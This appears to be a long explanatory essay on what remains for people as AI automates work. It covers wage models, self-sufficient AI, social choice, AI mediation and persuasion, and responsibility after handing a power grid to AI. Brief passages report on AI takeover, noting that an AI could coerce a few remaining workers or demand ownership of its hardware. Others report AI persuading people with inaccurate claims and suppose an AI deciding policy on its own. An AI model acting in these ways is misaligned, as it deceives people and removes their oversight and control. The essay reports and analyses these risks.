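Economists have modeled what happens to wages as machines come close to being able to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat work as a collection of tiny tasks that differ in complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. Output depends on all the tasks together, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, just as extra cooks in a restaurant do little to make up for a lack of plates.

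In this model, a unit of capital, such as a computer or robot, does as well as a unit of labour at any task that machines can do. People earn more than machines only because some tasks still need a person. Automation reduces the number of those tasks, which lowers wages. Building more machines makes people scarcer by comparison, which raises wages. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, people keep their advantage as long as

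share of tasks that machines can do < K / (K + L)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, and with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. If nobody built any more machines, a unit of labour would earn no more than a unit of capital once machines could do 82% of tasks (4.6/5.6). Only people could do the remaining 18%, but too many of them would be competing for that work for it to pay more.

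Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |
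| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and is 0.5 after the collapse, a cut of nearly two-thirds. It then stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. Output doubles about every four years, so labour's share of income halves about as often. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, notes that fast enough automation can lower wages even if machines never take over every task.

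The good outcome is also fragile in this model. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, and let it account for a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Wages could keep growing, however, if society reserved enough jobs for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, but society would give up a growing part of its output.

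In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers where the economy would end up if AI could do any kind of work given enough compute, and if the supply of compute grew without limit. He expects even the preference for a "human touch" to fade eventually. He argues that a parent would hardly refuse a sick child a far better doctor just because the doctor was a machine.

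Today people and computers multiply each other's output, so a better computer makes an accountant more valuable. Restrepo's main equation instead adds their contributions together. Total output equals the amount each unit of compute produces, multiplied by the sum of the world's compute and the compute it would take to replace all human workers. A small extra term covers work that machines could do but that isn't worth the compute. A person's contribution then stays the same however much compute there is. Her wage can be no higher than the cost of the compute that would replace her, which is the limit the cook faced at the start.

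The equation helps resolve the argument with Smith. In Restrepo's model, compute can always produce something, so it never becomes worthless, and human work therefore keeps some value too. But the price of compute levels off, and so do wages. Since output continues to grow, labour's share of income approaches zero.

How soon that would happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion, the world's computing power would have to double another 16 to 23 times. But AI might need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would shrink sooner.

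Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI, though some might earn less. If they earned less in total, a group of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off.

This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two start from different places. The economy in Restrepo's proof has no compute before AGI arrives, so workers who withdrew from the AI economy would leave nothing useful behind. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model start with machines that already make them more productive. Without machines, a person there would produce 0.5 units, which is also the wage after the collapse. So Restrepo's argument guarantees people only what they could produce without machines, which is much less than most of them earn now. It also assumes that the zone has land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges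 that if these were scarce, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, though he expects AI to help expand the supply.

### Bottlenecks

Automating most of a job may speed it up much less than people expect. Suppose a task takes ten hours and AI can take over nine of them. The remaining hour of work still has to be done, so the task can get at most ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. In general, if AI takes over a fraction p of the work, measured by time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − p). Making a process 100 times faster therefore requires automating at least 99% of it.

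In software, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If the 180% increase meant that coding became 2.8 times faster, and nothing else changed, coding would have been only about 36% of the work of releasing software. Coding activity is a crude measure, because a programmer who makes twice as many changes hasn't necessarily done twice as much useful work. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that other work, such as testing or deciding what to build, now holds releases back.

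A bottleneck protects the jobs of the people who work in it, but not necessarily anyone else's. If a ten-hour job now needs one hour of human work, a firm needs a tenth as many people to produce the same amount. Employment stays the same only if customers want about ten times as much, as shippers did when canals cut the cost of moving goods. Some bottlenecks may also persist because one mistake can cost far more than a cheap machine saves. Albrecht gives the examples of surgery and aviation, where employers may keep a human supervisor for this reason.

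Restrepo thinks that machines will eventually take over every bottleneck. Compute grows and the number of people doesn't, so if people kept certain essential jobs, the economy would soon have a glut of what machines made and a shortage of what people made. It would then be worth using compute for those jobs too. People would be left with what he calls "supplementary" work, which the economy can grow without having more of. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. He counts producing energy, policing and decision-making among the bottlenecks, so machines would take a large part in governing even if many people still had jobs.

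The path to full automation matters to people who are working now. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually. If compute is plentiful but it takes time to work out how to automate each job, pay would rise for workers whose skills had become the bottleneck, then drop suddenly when AI learned the last of those skills.

### What has happened to jobs so far

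By some tests, AI can already do much professional work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes OpenAI's GDPval, which tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals an average of seven hours. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. If the ability to do these tasks were enough to replace workers, there should be clear signs of it in employment figures.

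The clearest sign so far is among young workers. Tawil cites a Stanford study from November 2025 that found a 16% relative decline in employment since the release of ChatGPT among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the figure at 19% in an August 2026 update. There is a precedent for larger losses. Once the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, hand-weavers' wages and employment fell sharply, and many thousands lost their livelihoods.

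However, the Stanford study found no such change for older workers or for occupations that AI hardly affects, and the title of the 2026 update begins *No Widespread Displacement*. A relative decline means that one group did worse than another, and total employment may not have fallen. Other factors, such as overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, may have hurt young people in these occupations. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labour market at all.

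Official forecasters expect little disruption. According to Albrecht, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of software developers will grow by 17.9% between 2024 and 2034. He also finds that workers receive 67% of the value added in the industries that buy the most software, compared with 55% in the industries that buy the least. This is good evidence that earlier software did not push workers out of production, but that software needed a human user, and the dispute is about AI systems that might not need one.

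So the data are consistent with a modest effect on people starting their careers. They neither confirm nor refute the models of Restrepo or of Korinek and Suh, whose most dramatic results depend on machines being able to do nearly everything.

### Living as owners

Even if machines did all the work, people could still own them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that private wealth in capitalist countries belongs to people. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so someone who owned even a small share of that compute could live well without a wage.

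Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, compares people in such an economy to retirees. Most retired people no longer produce much, and younger workers could easily outcompete them, but they live on savings and pensions and keep their houses. The comparison is a useful reply to the assumption that people without jobs must be destitute.

But some people have nothing to retire on. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska, where a public fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays most residents a yearly sum. In 2014 it paid $1,884, too little to live on. If the payment grew by 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would exceed $50,000 after 20 years. Restrepo similarly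 suggests making compute a public resource whose returns everyone would share.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects that property depends on power. A deed or a share certificate is worth something only if courts and police will enforce it. Retirees are in a strong position because they vote, their children are among the people who run the courts and the police, and those people expect to retire one day too. Machines that had taken over enforcing the law would not grow old, and people nobody needed would have little to bargain with. Smith raises the related worry that AI might one day succeed in demanding ownership of the equipment it runs on.

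Millidge's objection doesn't prove that people would lose their property. Developers might build machines that respect ownership, or people might keep control of the courts. But it does limit what Barnett's comparison can show, because even if owning shares could replace a wage, the owners would still need something else to enforce their claims.

### Machines without people

An economy that paid people almost nothing might still depend on a few of them, perhaps to connect a cable under a floor or fix a pump at a mine. Self-sufficient AI would need nobody, even to make more copies of itself. As Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence, with anything like today's technology it would need robots to maintain power stations and buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. It would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out and survive disasters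 such as geomagnetic storms.

To run production without people, an AI would need machines as well as intelligence. It might know exactly how to run a power station but fail because people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra doubts that this would cause a long delay. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI becoming able to run them. In January 2026 she thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

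The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave less than a 10% chance that AI would stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Lee has reported on robots for years and found that they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere.

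Lee and Cotra disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Doing that is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly. She acknowledges that experts still argue about the hardware and says she would want to see measurements of how fast robotic hands are improving. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

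Repair may be the more serious obstacle. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. If the machines needed ten million robots and each broke down once a week, they would have to carry out 520 million repairs a year, and many of the robots would be busy repairing the others. If each robot broke down only once every five years, there would be two million repairs a year. An impressive video of a robot folding laundry doesn't show how often the robot breaks down.

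The machines would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the textbooks and equipment behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future AI to be able to learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error, doing it badly at first. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of minor suppliers they depend on, because the shortage of chips gives companies a reason to pay for the training.

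Cotra and Lee also differ on how many robots would be needed, so they could disagree about the date even if they agreed about the hands. Cotra speaks of needing millions, while Lee talks about 100 million or a billion. Cotra says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that once the design is good enough, one could extrapolate from the growth in production. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the number of robots would reach about ten million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after nearly 17, if none wore out. Lee thinks that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years.

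Humanoid robots may not be the only way to run production without people. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. There is very little evidence either way, since nobody has built such machines or an AI that could design them. Cotra's shorter forecast is based partly on this possibility, which is hard to test.

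Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would still need as automation advances. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. She thinks it could fall to thousands, with cameras on their heads and an AI giving them instructions through earpieces. Lee expects the number to stay far higher, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. For the same reason, he would take fast progress in specialised robots, with few humanoid ones, as a sign that people were still essential.

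He nonetheless accepts that AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions, while people only carried them out, a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries most about the stage when production needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because an AI trying to take over would then need to coerce or recruit only a few. An industry that still needed 5,000 technicians would fail her test of self-sufficiency, but it would not need the other eight billion people.

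## Which human problems would remain however capable AI became?

One common objection to the idea of human obsolescence is that the worst human problems don't come from a lack of intelligence. Wars continue although both sides know how to stop fighting. Children go hungry in countries that export food, and corrupt rulers stay in office although their corruption is widely known. In these cases, people lack agreement or the will to act, and a more intelligent machine would not necessarily give them either. If so, people will have important things to do however capable AI becomes.

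### The climate case

Climate change is the usual example of a problem that would remain. The writer Naomi Klein (2023), in *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are*, attacked the claim that AI would solve it. She was answering people like Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said that AI's risks were worth taking because the world's biggest problems are hard and he wanted people to be smarter. Klein replied that the obstacle was political. She argued that scientists had been telling governments what to do for decades, and that governments ignored them because following the advice would make trillions of dollars of fossil fuel assets worthless.

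Three years later, in the interview *Reframing Impact*, Klein argued that AI was making the politics worse. Solar power had just become cheaper than gas, and fossil fuel companies were worried about their markets, when data centre construction brought them new customers. She accepts that smaller AI systems, trained on carefully chosen data, could help people use renewable energy more efficiently. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* also grants that AI may help develop new solutions, but argues that it cannot close most of the gap between climate goals and results.

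Schmidt has since said that "we're not organized" to meet the climate goals and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to the critical essay *Is it worse to have no climate solutions*. So he and Klein agree that organisation is a large part of the difficulty. His bet makes sense only if AI could find a solution that needs less organisation than the existing ones.

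Suppose each of ten countries must decide whether to cut its emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 5, so all are better off. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts pays 5 to gain 1. A brilliant adviser who cared only about one country's interests would therefore tell it not to cut, and if all ten countries followed such advice, none would cut. If a new technology reduced the cost of a cut to less than 1 unit, however, every country would cut out of self-interest, without a treaty.

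Cheap solar power suggests that better technology can succeed, at least a little, where negotiation has failed. Klein mentions that renewables are getting cheaper and that India, Pakistan and China are becoming more serious about using them, which also supports her claim that the technology exists. But she objects to betting on AI to solve climate change, because people cannot both build vast numbers of data centres and cut emissions in time. An invention that arrives after the damage would be little help.

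### Four kinds of problem

Problems can persist because people don't know the facts, have conflicting interests, hold conflicting values, or fail to do what they agreed to do. Most large problems, including climate change, involve all four, and greater intelligence would help with some of these causes much more than others.

AI would help most where people lack facts. It might discover a better battery or predict a drought. It might even prevent some wars, because governments sometimes fight after overestimating their chances of winning, and a forecaster that both sides trusted could correct them. But people also have to use those facts well. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 414 people, in small groups, chose between candidates. Groups brought out the most facts about the right candidate when AI assisted the whole group. When AI assisted members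 individually, groups brought out fewer facts but were better at using the ones they had to make the right choice.

When interests conflict, AI could look for a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. If the owner of a house will accept £300,000 and a buyer will pay up to £320,000, a good mediator can find a price even if both hide their limits. If the buyer will pay only £280,000, no mediator can find one unless something else changes. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes a method for finding possible agreements and applies it to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. An AI model searched opinion-poll reports for arguments about eight clauses and found 29 that the researchers could use. Most of the Palestinian arguments favoured changes and most of the Israeli ones opposed them. The method could save a mediator expensive fieldwork, but opinion polls may not reveal the interests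 of a leader who would lose office by signing an agreement.

People who agree on the facts and have nothing to gain can still disagree about whether a forest matters apart from its use to humans, or how much the living owe to people not yet born. AI could show them that their principles are inconsistent or have consequences they dislike. It could discover which values are correct only if correct values exist, which philosophers dispute. Even if AI did discover them, people might not believe it.

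*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that even experts who agreed completely about values could face incommensurable options, where no common scale settles which is better. For example, a dam might protect a town from floods but drown a valley full of ancient temples. An AI that confidently announced the right answer in such a case would have misunderstood the choice.

AI could make failure to act easier to fix by drafting the plan, reminding the minister and doing much of the work, but some failures may conceal a conflict of interests. For example, a government that promises to cut emissions and never does may care more about cheap petrol. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that neglect slow dangers for visible crises, even when they know the slow dangers matter more. Sahoo expects AI to make this worse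 by selecting whatever news holds people's attention. His numerical evidence comes from his own simulation, so it shows what would follow from his assumptions, not that they are true.

Sometimes people don't agree on what the problem is. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), and poverty was one of their examples. Someone who thinks poverty is a lack of income will want to give poor people money, while someone who blames a lack of skills will want to build schools. The definition therefore largely determines the remedy. AI could predict what each remedy would do, but if it were told to "solve poverty", it would also have to choose the definition, and that would decide much of what people were arguing about.

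### Three voters and no majority

Some questions about what a group wants have no answer for AI to find. Suppose a committee of three must choose between a carbon tax (A), nuclear power stations (B) and wind farms (C):

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A: tax | B: nuclear | C: wind |
| Ben | B: nuclear | C: wind | A: tax |
| Carl | C: wind | A: tax | B: nuclear |

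Ana and Carl prefer the tax to nuclear power, Ana and Ben prefer nuclear power to wind, and Ben and Carl prefer wind to the tax. Whichever option the committee picks, two of its three members would rather have another. No option is the majority's choice, so even an AI that could read all three minds perfectly could not find one.

Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because every option gets three points. The committee could put two options to a vote and then put the winner against the third, but the option left out of the first vote would always win. If the committee starts with the tax against nuclear power, for example, wind wins. An AI that set the order of voting could therefore choose the result, even if it counted every vote correctly.

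Such cycles are not inevitable. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and only one in 18 of these produces a cycle. Real preferences aren't random. If the options lie on a single scale, such as low, medium and high tax rates, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, an odd number of voters will never produce a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that replacing majority voting does not remove the underlying difficulty. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings, of three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group. He wanted such a rule to meet three conditions:

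- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all three conditions. The points system, for example, breaks the second, because moving a third option up or down people's lists can change which of the other two comes out ahead. A superhuman AI would still have to use some rule to combine the rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it too.

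AI might avoid the theorem by using more information than rankings contain, such as how strongly people feel. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that comparing the strength of different people's feelings is questionable, and that people could exaggerate to get their way. A superhuman AI might detect the exaggeration, but someone would still have to decide how many people's mild preferences outweigh one person's intense preference. AI developers already face a version of this choice when they train models on feedback from people who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, argues that the training objective alone cannot determine how to combine those people's preferences.

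*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that any attempt to maximise collective welfare involves choosing between values. It accepts that human welfare has risen anyway, thanks to technology and to institutions that let people live with disagreement. So the theorem limits what AI could discover about the will of the people, but it is no reason to expect AI to govern worse than people do.

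### Finding a compromise

AI could also propose a new option. Suppose it offers the committee a small carbon tax that pays for a few wind farms and one nuclear power station, and all three members rank this compromise second. The compromise then beats each original option by two votes to one, because only one member prefers that option to the compromise. The committee now has a majority choice, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three options. AI that was good at inventing compromises could settle many disputes that look hopeless, but it could not guarantee that every dispute has one.

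*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that looks for such compromises, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the members. The members rank those drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote.

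In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred one. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training, so the result doesn't show that AI mediates better than a professional diplomat.

To see how people's opinions changed, Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which is zero when the group splits evenly and 100 points when it is unanimous. The gap grew by about eight points on average after AI mediation, but it didn't grow in groups that only read one another's opinions. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be an effect of mediation in general.

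The team also held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. The participants weren't making a binding decision, so they could endorse a paragraph about taxes without having to pay them.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* considers how AI mediation might work for larger groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system could look for agreement at each table, then between tables. Nobody had tested this, and the paper warns that seeking so many people's approval might produce short, bland statements.

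A later experiment suggests the worry is justified. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a website where AI agents interviewed people and then deliberated for them while they were away. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The statements that best represented the participants tended to be vague, and the one that would have been most useful to a policymaker represented them poorly. This makes sense, since naming who must do what, and by when, gives people something to object to. However, other AI models scored the statements, and the human participants might have judged them differently.

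Results from live discussions are less encouraging. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reviews recent studies and reports that AI facilitators rarely improve consensus and can subtly steer the outcome, although participants like having them. The Habermas Machine may have done well partly because its participants wrote in private instead of arguing face to face.

### Persuading, enforcing and deciding

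If people won't compromise, AI could try to change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

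AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. A persuader that could talk to people every week might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test that.

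Persuasion could break the committee's cycle. If AI persuaded Carl to swap his second and third choices, nuclear power would beat both rivals. If it persuaded Ben to swap his instead, the tax would win, and if it persuaded Ana, wind would. Whoever chose which member to persuade would in effect decide the policy. The AI's arguments would not need to be true, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. However, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them.

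People may remain hostile to each other even after they stop disagreeing. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which six-minute conversations with a chatbot brought some Americans' views on support for Ukraine closer together. The effect was weaker a month later, and the conversations did little to improve how people felt about the other side.

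AI might be more useful for enforcing agreements. In the example of the ten countries, a fine of more than 4 units for failing to cut emissions would make cutting worthwhile for each of them. AI could monitor every power station and impose the fine automatically, so no government would have to fear that the others were cheating. But the governments would have to agree to the fine, and it would deter them only if they could not switch the system off to avoid paying. More reliable enforcement would also make it harder for them to correct a mistake in the treaty.

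Finally, AI could choose wind itself and build the wind farms while Ana, Ben and Carl were still arguing. They would still disagree, but their disagreement would no longer delay anything.

### Who would deal with the problems that remain?

Even if a problem persists, people may not be the ones who deal with it. Under colonial rule, villagers went on disagreeing about land and water, and no amount of intelligence on a governor's part would have made them want the same things. But a governor they had not chosen could settle their disputes, so they had little control over the result.

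The objection therefore shows that some human problems would remain, but not that people would keep their part in running the world. Disagreement could even lead them to give it up sooner. A parliament that has failed for ten years to agree on a pension reform may be relieved to let AI write one, especially when competition already rewards states that hand decisions over to AI.

Jedlička, who argued that people would resist gradual disempowerment, borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that handing over decisions is inevitable. But people disagree, and a few of them may make the choice for everyone else. Klein's account of climate politics illustrates how even an entirely political problem can exclude most people from the decisions. She blames an alliance of technology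 companies, fossil fuel companies and governments, and says that the public is "really not part of this at all".

### Solutions that need people

Some problems, though, can be solved only if particular people take part. A surgeon, for example, needs her patient's consent before operating. Even if AI predicted with complete accuracy that the patient would agree, he would not yet have consented. Low and colleagues cite a proposed standard that AI representatives should reach the same collective outcome as the people they represent would have reached. An agent could meet this standard without its user taking part or even hearing of the question.

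Giving people a chance to object is not enough if they don't use it. Users of Habermolt could correct anything their agents had said for them, but only eight of the 91 users whose agents were hosted on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions began with the same phrase, which gives some reason to doubt that the agents knew their users well.

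Only the person who was wronged can forgive. If a man steals from his sister, AI can return the money, help him write an apology and explain to her why he did it, but it cannot forgive him on her behalf. It might persuade her to forgive him, but if it did so by sending her false claims faster than she could check them, he would have reason to wonder whether she had really forgiven him.

Self-government is a similar problem, because a country that wants to govern itself doesn't get what it wants from a wise foreign ruler, even one who passes the laws its citizens would have passed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection to the Habermas Machine, that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is supposed to express. Tessler and colleagues did let participants write, criticise and rank for themselves,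 so the objection is stronger against systems such as Habermolt, where agents do most of this.

Participation can be slow. American doctors, patients and officials spent 20 years replacing the formula for allocating donated kidneys, which critics had accused of treating some groups unfairly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how public consultations produced a formula with ten variables that doctors and patient groups praised. AI might have proposed the same formula in an afternoon and spared many patients years of unfair treatment. That would have been better if everyone had wanted only fair allocation, but some participants also wanted a say in how their society decides who gets a kidney, and they could have that only by taking part. Faster consultation, perhaps with AI summarising what people said, could have met both demands better.

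Most of the problems in the original objection don't need people in this way. A hungry child is fed whether a parent or a machine brings the food, and a cut in emissions would have the same effect on the atmosphere whoever ordered it. An outside power can impose a ceasefire, though it cannot make former enemies forgive each other. Whether AI could solve misrule depends on what people object to. A competent AI government could deal with bad roads and corrupt judges without people's help, but its competence would not help if they object to being ruled by someone they cannot remove.

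## Who would be responsible for human survival and well-being?

People who cannot remove a ruler can still blame that ruler. The meaning of "responsible" determines whether they could also sensibly blame an AI and, if not, who would answer to them.

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a sea captain to distinguish four meanings of responsibility. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that duty came with his position (role responsibility). He drank every night and lost the ship, so he was responsible for causing the loss (causal responsibility), although he said the winter storms were responsible. A court found him responsible, meaning that it could punish him (liability responsibility). Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane enough to understand and control them (capacity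 responsibility).

### A town that forgot how to run its grid

Suppose a town council owns the local power grid. Twelve operators run it until an AI system proves better at the job, and the council votes seven to two to hand the grid over. It then stops training operators, and one of the twelve retires each year. For twenty years the grid works better than ever. One January night, the AI makes an error during a storm and shuts down the grid, and nobody in the town knows how to restart it. Thirty people die of cold before engineers arrive from elsewhere.

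The council had role responsibility throughout, because the law made it responsible for the town's electricity and buying an AI did not change the law. The AI had a job, but it didn't obviously have a duty. A thermostat has the job of keeping a room warm, but nobody thinks it has failed in a duty when the room gets cold.

Causal responsibility applies more widely. The error, the storm, the missing operators and the council's vote all contributed to the deaths. Causing something doesn't require understanding, so the AI can be responsible in this sense, just as the storm can.

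After a disaster, people usually argue about liability, meaning who deserves moral blame and who must legally pay or be punished. Someone can be legally liable without deserving blame. For example, a court may order a company to pay for a faulty product even if nobody at the company did anything wrong.

Hart used "capacity" to mean the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it and act accordingly. Nearly every adult in the town has this ability. An AI that could explain why the hospital should get power before the ice rink, and acted on that explanation, would fit much of Hart's description, though one could still doubt that it understood anything. Even if it had this capacity, it is hard to see what blaming or punishing it would achieve unless it cared about being blamed or had something to lose.

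### Does responsibility end with control?

Imagine that a woman named Mara joined the town council six months before the grid failed. Neither she nor anyone else in the town can restart it. According to an old principle, usually credited to Kant and known as "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so Mara has no duty to restart the grid. If superhuman AI ran everything that human survival depended on, and people could neither do the work themselves nor overrule the AI, everyone would be in Mara's position. It seems to follow that nobody would be responsible for human survival.

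That conclusion is too broad, because people who lose control of something can usually still do something about it. Mara cannot restart the grid, but she can open the school as a shelter, call for engineers and, once the power is back, vote to train new operators.

The principle also applies to what people ought to do now, not to what they deserve blame for. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave the example of a man who promises at noon to meet a friend at six, then goes to a film that starts at five. At six he can no longer be there on time, but his friend can rightly complain. Sinnott-Armstrong thought the man still ought to be there, which would make the principle false. One can also keep the principle and say that the man did wrong by going to the film.

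Under this second approach, which philosophers call tracing, people are responsible for an outcome they could not prevent at the time if an earlier choice of theirs led to it. The usual example is a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly when he hits a cyclist, but who was sober when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. In the town, the seven councillors who voted for the handover would be responsible for what the council can no longer prevent in year twenty. Mara, who may have been at school when they voted, would be excused.

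Tracing works well for the driver because he made one choice, alone and under no pressure, and knew what it could lead to. The handover differed in all these ways.

Many people contributed to the town's loss of operators over many years. Suppose that restarting the grid takes five operators. The town still had enough after seven retirements, but the eighth left it with four. The council of year eight could say that it only did what seven earlier councils had done, and the earlier councils could say that the town was still safe when they left office. Even the seven councillors who voted for the original motion could each say that it would have passed without their vote. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. It makes blame hard to divide but doesn't remove it. The council was a continuing body, and part of its role was to count the town's operators.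 Any councillor who knew that nobody was training replacements could have worked out when the number would fall below five.

The councillors could also say that they didn't foresee the disaster. Manuel Vargas raised this objection to tracing in 2005, using the example of a boy who makes himself into a jerk at 15 to become popular and, as a manager many years later, is cruel to the employees he lays off. By then he may be unable to behave better, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that it is enough that he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Similarly, the councillors could not have predicted a storm in year twenty, but they could easily have foreseen that people would forget how to do what they no longer practised. Cotra, Kulveit and others have published fairly detailed warnings about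 handing over whole societies, so the people who make those decisions will find it hard to claim that nobody could have known.

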